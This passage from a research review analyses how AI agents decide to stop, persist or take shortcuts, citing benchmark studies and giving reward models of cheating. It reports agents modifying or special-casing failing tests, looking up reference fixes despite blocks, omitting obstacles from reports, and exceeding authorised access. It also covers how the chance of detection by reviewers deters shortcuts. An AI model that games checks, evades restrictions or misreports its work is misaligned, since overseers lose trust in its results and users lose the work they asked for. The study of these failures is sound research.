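An agent may also continue when it should stop for a reason other than a low chance of success. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as contradictory instructions, a missing tool or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

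The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the first versions and abstained correctly in 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting both versions right in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini was better at acting, whereas Opus was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly.

Many of these tasks test whether an agent should begin, so they are less direct evidence about quitting than tasks where the problem appears partway through. In 74% of the failures on that second kind of task, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's result and continued anyway. Models refused about equally often when acting would have changed something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file (63%), and when the task asked only for information (62%). A model that weighed expected gains should usually be more cautious about actions it can't undo.

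The type of problem mattered much more. The models got both versions right in 67% of pairs when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but in only 28% when its sources conflicted. An agent without the tool can't produce the result, while an agent with conflicting sources can pick one and produce something that looks finished.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, attribute unwarranted action to "compliance bias", a tendency to proceed that agents acquire because their training rewards and benchmark scores both count proceeding as correct. This bias could also make an agent keep working on a bug it can't fix. It doesn't explain as well why GPT-5.5 left most of its AutoLab budget unused, unless handing in a result promptly also counts as complying.

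### Whether both errors have one cause

Agents might stop when their work looks complete, regardless of how much further work would improve it. This would explain why they sometimes stop too early, as on AutoLab, and sometimes continue until the budget runs out, as when a test keeps failing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of the 660 unsuccessful runs were still going at the 90-minute limit. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself, often wrongly confident that it had finished. Some of the runs that reached the limit were making real progress, so the 79% overstates how often agents persisted fruitlessly.

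Agents' final checks also look more like a step in finishing than a search for information. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked agents to write programs that play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization, and gave them no budget or deadline. Before stopping, most of the models usually retested an unchanged program, mainly on cases they had already used. In the dungeon game that the study examined most closely, the same program always gets the same result on the same case, so repeating a case can't reveal anything new. On Russell and Wefald's theory, the repeated test has no value and the agent should skip it.

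But the same study found many stops that apparent completion doesn't explain. In 91% of sessions with the dungeon game, the agent never saw a result showing the task as solved. Each model tended to end these sessions after a typical amount of text, from about 102,000 newly read tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models with enough data, the median amount varied by no more than 15% between games, although individual sessions differed two- or threefold. A learned habit about how long to work could produce this pattern. Huang and Xiao fitted their account of it after seeing the data and didn't examine the models' training, so the origin of any such habit is unknown. By contrast, all 14 of GPT-6 Astra's voluntary stops came after it had seen evidence of success.

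Both errors could instead come from an agent that weighs gains and costs correctly but overestimates its own progress. It would abandon a mediocre result because it thought little was left to gain, and persist with a hopeless one because it thought success was near. The underestimates of remaining cost fit this explanation well. Zheng and colleagues' results don't exclude it, because their agents couldn't see what other runs had scored and so couldn't calculate how much room they had to improve.

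Telling agents what other runs had scored would help to show whether they stop because they expect little gain from more work or because the task looks complete. If expected gain determines when an agent stops, it should work longer when it is far behind the other runs and stop sooner when it is ahead. An agent that stops because the task looks complete should stop after its next submission regardless of the other scores. The agents would have to see these scores without being told to match them, since that instruction would change what counts as complete.

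Some models of quitting already fit these stops poorly. Agents on AutoLab and FrontierSWE are more likely to stop soon after an improvement, whereas a forager using a simple form of Charnov's rule would leave when its recent rate of gain had fallen. The agents also don't behave as if continuing were free and always worth trying, which is what the opportunity-cost view predicts for an agent with one task, no trained effort cost and a realistic idea of what remains to be gained. If apparent completion turns out to trigger most stops, the common rule would also fail to describe how agents quit, because neither the gain from the next step nor its cost would determine when they leave. Training could still explain such a habit without an effort cost. In many training tasks, handing in an answer ends the run, so a model may have learned that nothing comes after it.

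## Whether past investment keeps agents on a failing course

DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept working on AutoLab tasks when there was little left to gain. In a person, that might be a sunk cost effect, a pull to continue because of past investment. An agent's history records every turn it has taken, so it could show the same effect if the model treats past effort as a reason to continue. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

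### Written dilemmas

In September 2026, Bose gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B short business dilemmas about whether to continue a project (*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*). Only some versions included a sentence about earlier investment. The sunk-cost effect is the difference in how often the model chose to continue with and without that sentence.

Bose measured this difference in 12 conditions, with 160 responses in each. The conditions varied in whether the prompt named the psychological experiment or presented the dilemma as routine work, whether the project came from the textbook version or was invented, and whether the model had no assigned personality, a warm and cooperative one, or a sceptical and independent one. The difference was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

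Bose also told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. This separates the effect of past spending from hopes for the project, but it makes the answer easy. If the model almost always abandons the project, the test can't detect a slight pull towards continuing.

In October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues reported in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* how Jev 1.13.0 answered an investment problem from Arkes and Blumer and an adapted version. Jev chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each, so they could detect an effect of past spending even when it didn't change the choice. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest, but earlier spending raised its average probability of investing. In the original problem, the probability rose from 1.0% to 5.9% or 7.1%, depending on the order of the options. In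 the adapted version, it rose from 0.0% to just over 9%.

These shifts are small in percentage points, but in the original problem earlier spending multiplied the odds of investing by six to eight. If it did the same to an evenly balanced choice, the probability of investing would rise from 50% to between 86% and 88%. Imperatrice and colleagues didn't test a balanced choice, so this calculation is only a reason to test one. The shift might also come from a higher estimate of the project's chances, as it may have for Arkes and Blumer's students.

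Other results also conflict. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one evaluation that found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and another in which the effect varied in strength and even direction between models.

### Investments with roles and colleagues

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (August 2025), Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, adapting a 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of earlier investment. Staw's participants were most likely to do this when they had chosen the failing course themselves.

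In the basic version, the model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. In comparison trials, a predecessor had made the first choice. After poor results, the failing division received an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. After good results, the chosen division received about $14 million regardless of who had chosen it. Being responsible for a failure therefore led the model to invest slightly less in the failing division, whereas Staw found that it led people to invest more.

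The model also played an adviser, and in 500 trials it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in the failing division after poor results. This is weaker evidence against a sunk-cost effect than it looks, because the model turned down nearly every plan. It endorsed moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time.

Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. It occurred in 46.2% of the 249 pairs in which one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of the 251 pairs that decided jointly as peers. But every pair was responsible for the earlier choice and had seen poor results. Without pairs that had inherited the choice for comparison, the experiment can't show that past investment mattered. Two peers may instead agree with whichever proposal comes up first.

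The published figures for the pairs are also inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division is 0.99 for peer pairs and 0.46 for the other pairs, but 0.49 overall, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size.

In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly all of the 2,000 trials. But the executive also had stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce under way and a child's tuition to pay. The stock options alone would be a reason to fund the division, even without any past investment. Barkett and colleagues didn't run a version that kept these pressures and removed the history, so the result shows that the model can play a compromised executive but doesn't show that sunk costs influenced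 its allocation.

### A game in which switching destroys progress

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence over many decisions, using a fishing game adapted from one that psychologists had used to study people. In each of 300 rounds, the player sees offers of crab, octopus and fish and adds one of them to a net. A full net earns a point. The net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another empties it. The offers drift from round to round and sometimes jump, which can make it worth abandoning a partly filled net.

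Suppose a net with room for 33 units contains 20 units of crab, and the offers stay at 3 units of crab and 9 of fish per round. Filling the net with crab takes five more rounds, while starting again with fish takes four, so the player should switch. If the net held 25 units of crab, finishing would take three rounds, and the player should stay. The crab in the net still brings the player closer to a point, so it isn't strictly a sunk cost.

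The researchers therefore measured persistence beyond what this progress justifies. They calculated the value of abandoning the net at each decision and then found the value at which a player was equally likely to stay or switch. This indifference point is zero for an ideal player, positive for one who stays too long and negative for one who leaves too soon. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Switches that went to the best alternative |
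|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to have an indifference point. It abandoned its first choice of animal once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, switched too often. It also frequently gave invalid answers, so its early switching may be partly noise.

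Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people did, but the resemblance may be superficial. Qwen3 filled fewer nets and chose worse replacements, so its persistence score may reflect generally poor play. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

Claude's persistence probably has little to do with the contents of the net. Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment was a game in which players chose which potion to brew and tried to discover its recipe. Switching potions didn't destroy anything. In a version with made-up words instead of potions and ingredients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still repeated its previous goal 94% of the time, although only 17% of its attempts succeeded. A general tendency to repeat the last choice would explain its behaviour in both games.

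### Why the results differ

The model never actually spent anything in the written dilemmas, but that can't be the whole reason it doesn't show the sunk-cost effect, because Arkes and Blumer's students showed the effect when they were only imagining the investment.

Whether the model recognises the problem may matter more. Writing about sunk costs usually calls acting on them a fallacy, so a model that recognises the problem has probably also learned the recommended answer. In Bose's study, naming a classic conformity experiment raised the rate at which gpt-oss-120B went along with a group's wrong answer from 0% to 83%. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect. The model may be giving the response it associates with each experiment, conforming in the first and avoiding the fallacy in the second.

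The sunk-cost effect was also absent when the projects were invented, so its absence doesn't depend on memorised wording, but a model could still recognise the structure of the problem under new details. For other biases, a small change to the problem can matter a great deal. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses and an adapted version wrongly in all 500, but it made the same choices in both versions of the sunk-cost problem.

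Barkett and colleagues' pairs and their compromised executive both involve causes other than past investment. The pairs involve agreement with a colleague, and the executive has a present financial interest. The fishing game has no textbook answer for the model to recall, and it gives the model a history of its own choices. That makes it more like an agent's run than the dilemmas are, but a history of choices can affect behaviour in ways unrelated to investment.

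### What else the history contains

Useful progress can make it right to finish a job that was a mistake to start. Suppose an agent is converting 40 files at 20 cents each and learns after 30 files that the finished conversion will be worth only $5. The whole job costs $8, so the agent should have declined it if it had known this at the start. But the remaining 10 files cost only $2, so it should continue. An observer who saw only that the agent kept going after the bad news might wrongly call this a sunk-cost effect.

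The history also contains evidence about the chance of success. Failed repairs usually suggest a lower chance, but if they have ruled out all but one location for the fault, the next attempt may be the most promising so far. Zheng and colleagues found that continuing a stalled run is often better than restarting it.

Earlier errors can also lead an agent to make more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models performed a long series of simple steps better when they could see only the most recent turns, which contained fewer of their own mistakes. Hiding the earlier turns worked because the task didn't require a long memory. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering removed it. An agent that tries the same failed fix five times may therefore be copying a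 pattern in its history. It would look committed to the fix even if its past investment had no influence on its choice.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu separated some of these influences. They wrote small collections of fictional documents in which one trail led to the answer to a question and another led nowhere. Before a model began, they gave it either a fabricated history of ten searches along the dead-end trail or, for comparison, a history of nearly the same length with ten searches about unrelated documents. The model then had 12 tool calls of its own. They counted it as having switched if any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

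After the unrelated history, eight of nine models always switched. The dead-end history reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven models and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell the most, from 87% to 23.5%. The length of the history can't explain these drops. But the dead-end history also supplied names and leads, so the models may have been following those without giving any weight to the work already done.

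Xiao and Yu also gave models identical notes, described either as their own work or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in how often any of ten models switched, and for eight of them they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the notes were described as a previous assistant's. Attachment to its own work would predict the opposite, and the difference could be chance.

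In a further test, the models did the early work themselves, but the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Nine of the ten models then switched in 78–99% of the runs that reached an unsteered search, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 49%. But many runs ended before that point. Qwen3-Next reached an unsteered search in only 25 of 200 runs, so its 96% switching rate may reflect runs in which it was unusually persistent in searching.

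### The same workspace with a different past

Xiao and Yu didn't vary the amount spent separately from the content of the work. A matched-workspace test would separate the two by keeping the files and evidence the same and changing only what the experimenter tells the agent about its past.

The experimenter would pause an agent partway through a failing repair, save the files, and summarise which fixes had failed and what each failure ruled out. New copies of the agent would start from those files and that summary, with equal budgets. The experimenter would tell half the copies that they had done the work themselves and the other half that another agent had. Within each half, some copies would be told that the work had cost $2 so far, and others that it had cost $200. Every copy could continue with the current approach, try a different one or report failure.

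An agent might reasonably take the $200 already spent as a sign that the bug is hard, or that the user badly wants it fixed. To prevent this inference, the prompt could specify that two providers charge very different prices for the same attempts, and that each further attempt will cost 20 cents whichever provider did the earlier work.

An agent that follows the common rule should continue equally often in all four conditions. Continuing more often after $200 than after $2 would be a sunk-cost effect. If the agent continued more often with its own work, it might be attached to that work or might just trust its own notes more. To distinguish these, the experimenter could ask separate copies of the agent to estimate the chance of success and check whether their estimates are also higher for the agent's own work.

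The test should use a bug on which agents continue about half the time when the prompt doesn't mention past spending, because Bose's lopsided dilemmas could have hidden a small effect. Even then, reliably detecting a 10-percentage-point difference would take nearly 400 runs in each of the two conditions.

The answer would also affect harness design. If agents stick with a failing course only when the work is their own, handing the decision to a separate model, as Ramp did, should help. If they respond to the amount spent, whoever spent it, the separate model may make the same mistake unless the harness doesn't show it the amount.

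## Whether agents take shortcuts to save effort

An agent that can't get a program to pass a test can sometimes take a shortcut, an action that satisfies the check on a task without doing the work the task was meant to require. For example, it might change the test instead of repairing the program. In models of human behaviour, people tend to choose the easier of two tasks with the same reward, and agents might take shortcuts for the same reason. If they do, each shortcut is evidence of an effort cost. But a shortcut often also raises the chance of passing, which would give even an agent with no effort cost a reason to take it.

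### When a shortcut earns more reward

Suppose that honest work passes the check with probability 0.3 after 40 turns, that a shortcut passes with probability 0.9 after 5 turns, and that passing earns a reward of 1. With no step penalty in training, the shortcut's expected reward is 0.6 higher. A penalty of 0.01 per turn lowers the expected reward by 0.40 for honest work and 0.05 for the shortcut, which widens the gap to 0.95. Training can therefore teach an agent to take shortcuts even without an effort cost, though an effort cost strengthens the incentive.

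Now suppose that a reviewer catches a shortcut with probability d, and that the agent then loses K points. Let h and s be the chances of passing by honest work and by the shortcut, m and n the turns they take, and λ the penalty per turn. Honest work earns more than the shortcut when:

dK > (s − h) + λ(m − n)

In the example, the expected loss dK has to exceed 0.6 without a step penalty and 0.95 with one. If the reviewer catches half of all shortcuts, K has to exceed 1.2 without the step penalty and 1.9 with it. The agent can also report failure immediately, which earns nothing here. The best choice in each row is in bold.

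| Penalty per turn | Expected loss from being caught | Honest work | Shortcut | Reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.10 | **0.85** | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | −0.10 | **0.15** | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.05 | **0** |

When the expected loss is 0.7, the step penalty alone makes the agent switch from honest work to the shortcut. A larger loss deters the shortcut, but the agent still doesn't return to honest work, because the step penalty for 40 turns exceeds the value of a 30% chance of success.

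Effort matters most on tasks that the agent can do honestly. If honest work succeeded 95% of the time and nobody checked for shortcuts, it would earn 0.05 more expected reward than a shortcut without a step penalty, but a penalty of only 0.0015 per turn would make the shortcut the better option. An agent that saves effort can therefore be expected to take shortcuts even on tasks it can solve, while one that only tries to pass can be expected to take them mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

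*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on 20 coding tasks and found that shortcut attempts tended to cluster on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. This suggests the models took shortcuts to pass, but they may also have been saving effort, because hard tasks usually take more turns, so a shortcut saves more work. Twenty tasks are too few to distinguish these explanations.

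### More shortcuts at higher effort

Another way to look for effort saving is to compare reasoning effort settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026) did this on 44 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. People had already fixed these issues, and the agent's files included the project's later history, where it could find the reference solution. The researchers then reran the same tasks with that history removed and most of the internet blocked. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol.

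| | Low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference solution | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Tried to find the answer online despite the block | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Tasks solved with the history available | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tasks solved with the history removed | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Average cost of a task solved at every setting | $0.27 | $1.24 |
| Average model calls on those tasks | 14.7 | 28.4 |

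The agent looked up answers far more at the highest effort setting than at the lowest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it did so to save effort. The look-ups also didn't make its runs short, since very high effort cost about 4.5 times as much as low effort even on tasks that low effort had already solved.

In one pair of runs, looking up the reference solution added work because the agent had already repaired the bug itself. With reasoning turned off, the agent made the repair from the issue description and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At very high effort, it did the same work, then found the reference solution, replaced its own repair with it, and checked that the two files matched. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

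Agents could still be taking shortcuts to save effort, because higher effort settings make honest work longer and a shortcut then saves more. The total costs can't rule this out, because nobody knows how long the same runs would have been without the look-ups. But saving effort doesn't easily explain why an agent would look up the answer after finishing the job. Some developers also train higher settings by penalising tokens less. If OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6-sol, the model looked up answers most often at the setting where its training penalised tokens least.

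A more plausible explanation is that higher effort makes the agent gather more information of every kind. On the tasks without the history, all eight models in the study also checked their work more at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. Looking for an existing fix is a normal part of programming, and it counted as a shortcut here only because the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could work out a repair itself. The result may not carry over to shortcuts such as changing a test.

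The researchers ran each agentic task only once per setting, so when an agent solved a task at one setting and failed it at another, the difference may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in look-ups, from 7 of the 44 tasks to 33. To check costs, the researchers also analysed four runs per setting on 113 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. GPT-5.6-sol's cost again rose about fourfold on tasks it solved at every setting. That check didn't cover look-ups, so the evidence for their rise still comes from single runs of one model.

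A Cursor audit, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), suggests that other models do something similar. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Without access to the fixes, its success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model therefore both retrieved the fix and passed in about 55% of all runs. Since its success rate fell by only 14 points without access, it could probably have solved around three-quarters of those tasks anyway. A model that saves effort would take shortcuts on tasks it can solve, but so would a model that prefers the more reliable method, since a known fix is more likely to work than a new one.

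Jain compared effort settings on a different benchmark and found a weaker pattern than the one for GPT-5.6-sol. Blocking access lowered Opus 4.8's score by 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum. It lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.1 points at medium effort and 3.4 at very high. These figures measure how much the score depended on access, not how often the agent looked for answers, but they provide no evidence that low effort encourages shortcuts.

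### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so honest work cannot pass them. The tasks are based on 103 hard programming problems and 349 real software issues, and Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected result, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the tests also contradicted each other. For the software issues, Zhong and colleagues kept an alteration only if the known correct repair and the unrepaired program both failed the new tests.

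The agent's instructions were to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to modify the tests. A pass therefore meant the agent had violated the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software issues and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. o3 passed 49% of the conflicting issues, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

Some of the altered tests had defects that Zhong and colleagues hadn't intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting software issues because the changed test files were broken. An agent that repaired such a file might count as cheating, and one that left it alone couldn't pass, so the published cheating rates could be somewhat too high or too low.

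Saving effort explains little of this cheating, because most of it doesn't depend on a chance to avoid retries. Agents could normally submit up to ten times, so passing let them avoid further attempts. But allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting software issues only from 33% to 38%.

Letting agents stop made a much larger difference. Although the prompt told agents to stop at a faulty test, the harness sent them back to work after every failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting issues fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Success on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly.

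The flag gave agents an outside option, but it was also the quickest way to end the run, so an agent that saves effort would use it too. Jain found the reverse effect, with agents trying to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

The wording of the task also mattered. On programming problems whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one prompt and 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating counted under that prompt may have been guesses about which instruction the user cared about more.

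The best evidence for effort saving in these experiments is that agents cheated more on software issues whose original versions were easier. All the altered tasks are impossible to solve honestly, so the chance of honest success can't explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires the agent to understand the code, which takes longer on a hard issue. Agents may take shortcuts more often when the shortcuts take less work, or they may fail at more of the shortcuts they try on hard issues.

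### The same conflict in newer models

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested the idea again in September and October 2026 with 20 small Python functions, such as one that recognises palindromes. Each function had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The prompt instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also stated that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. Each model had 120 runs.

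| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Confusion doesn't explain these rates, because the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating runs. Saving effort doesn't explain them well either, because the functions are only a few lines long and a shortcut could take more work than an honest answer. In one task, Gemini wrote a correct function and then added an exception for the faulty test. It could have left out the exception, submitted the correct function and reported the conflict.

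Telling agents that they had repeatedly failed and been criticised raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek from 68% to 86%, while the rate was 67% after a threat of shutdown. Neither message changed the cost of a turn. The rise after the failure message fits the imitation view better, and so does the extra cheating seen when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector. But that rise comes from an exploratory analysis, and the planned test, which combined the two kinds of pressure, found no reliable effect.

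The study also varied the prospect of being caught by telling some agents that a human auditor would review every change to the files. GPT-5.6's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi's from 95% to 43%, but the rates of the other three models that cheated barely changed. The effect was again unreliable in the planned test, which didn't include Kimi. The message named no penalty, so it is hard to say how large a K these models should have assumed.

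None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs with a clearer instruction. The researchers told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing and explain why, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. The prompt still said that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. Because the instruction both made reporting acceptable and forbade the shortcut, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. But the instruction didn't reduce the effort of honest work, which an explanation based on effort would require.

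Claude can still take some kinds of shortcuts, despite the two Claude models' clean record. *Coding or Cheating?* used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and concluded that recent Claude models had overcome earlier problems with cheating, but Jain found that the same model retrieved known fixes in most of its successes. Whether an agent takes shortcuts depends a great deal on which ones are available and what the researchers count as a shortcut.

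How often agents take shortcuts can also change quickly between versions of a model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results from a test with difficult or impossible tasks, based on a July incident in which its agents gained unauthorised access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goals in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### Obstacles left out of reports

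An agent can also make unfinished work look finished by leaving problems out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

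Saving effort seems an unlikely reason for an agent not to report a missing file, since mentioning it takes one sentence at the end of a run that may have used thousands of tokens. More likely, the agent omits it because a report without obstacles looks more successful to whoever checks it. The effect of the instructions fits this explanation, because they can make honest reporting part of the task without reducing the effort of writing that sentence.

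Training for brevity might still partly explain why obstacles are left out of reports. OpenAI says both models get better results with fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to write shorter reports might drop obstacles along with other details. If brevity is the cause, the model should also leave out good news of the same length, such as an extra test that passed. If it drops only the obstacles, it is more likely to be making its work look complete.

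### Changing one cause at a time

In most of these experiments, the effort required, the chance of honest success and the value of reporting failure either vary together or stay fixed. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to use tasks where the choice is close and change one factor at a time.

In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.005 per turn and an expected loss of 0.65 from being caught, the shortcut is slightly better than honest work. Any one of three changes makes another choice better.

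| Change | Honest work | Shortcut | Reporting failure at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | **0.23** | 0 |
| No penalty per turn | **0.30** | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest work succeeds half the time | **0.30** | 0.23 | 0 |
| Reporting failure earns 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | **0.50** |

The last row assumes that the agent can still report failure if honest work or the shortcut doesn't pass. An agent that weighed everything would stop taking the shortcut after any of the three changes. If it stopped only when turns became free, saving effort would be the best explanation. If it stopped only when honest work became more likely to succeed, it was probably taking the shortcut to pass. If it stopped only when reporting failure earned something, it had lacked an acceptable way to fail.

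Each change has to leave the other two conditions the same. Reporting failure shouldn't end the run sooner in one condition than in another, or it would also save effort, as the flag did in ImpossibleBench. A hint that makes success more likely usually shortens the work too, so a better comparison would use tasks that take about the same number of turns but have different success rates. The reasoning effort setting is a poor substitute for a cost per turn, because it also changes how widely the agent searches.

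A stated price might have no effect, as in Ramp's tests, so the researcher should also vary the effort cost in training. Two copies of a model could train on the same tasks, one with a penalty for each step and one without, in an environment with no shortcuts, so that neither copy could learn there that shortcuts are rewarded. Both copies would then attempt tasks that can be done either honestly or by a shortcut. If the copy trained with the penalty took more shortcuts, and the two copies were equally good at honest work, the effort cost would be the likely cause.
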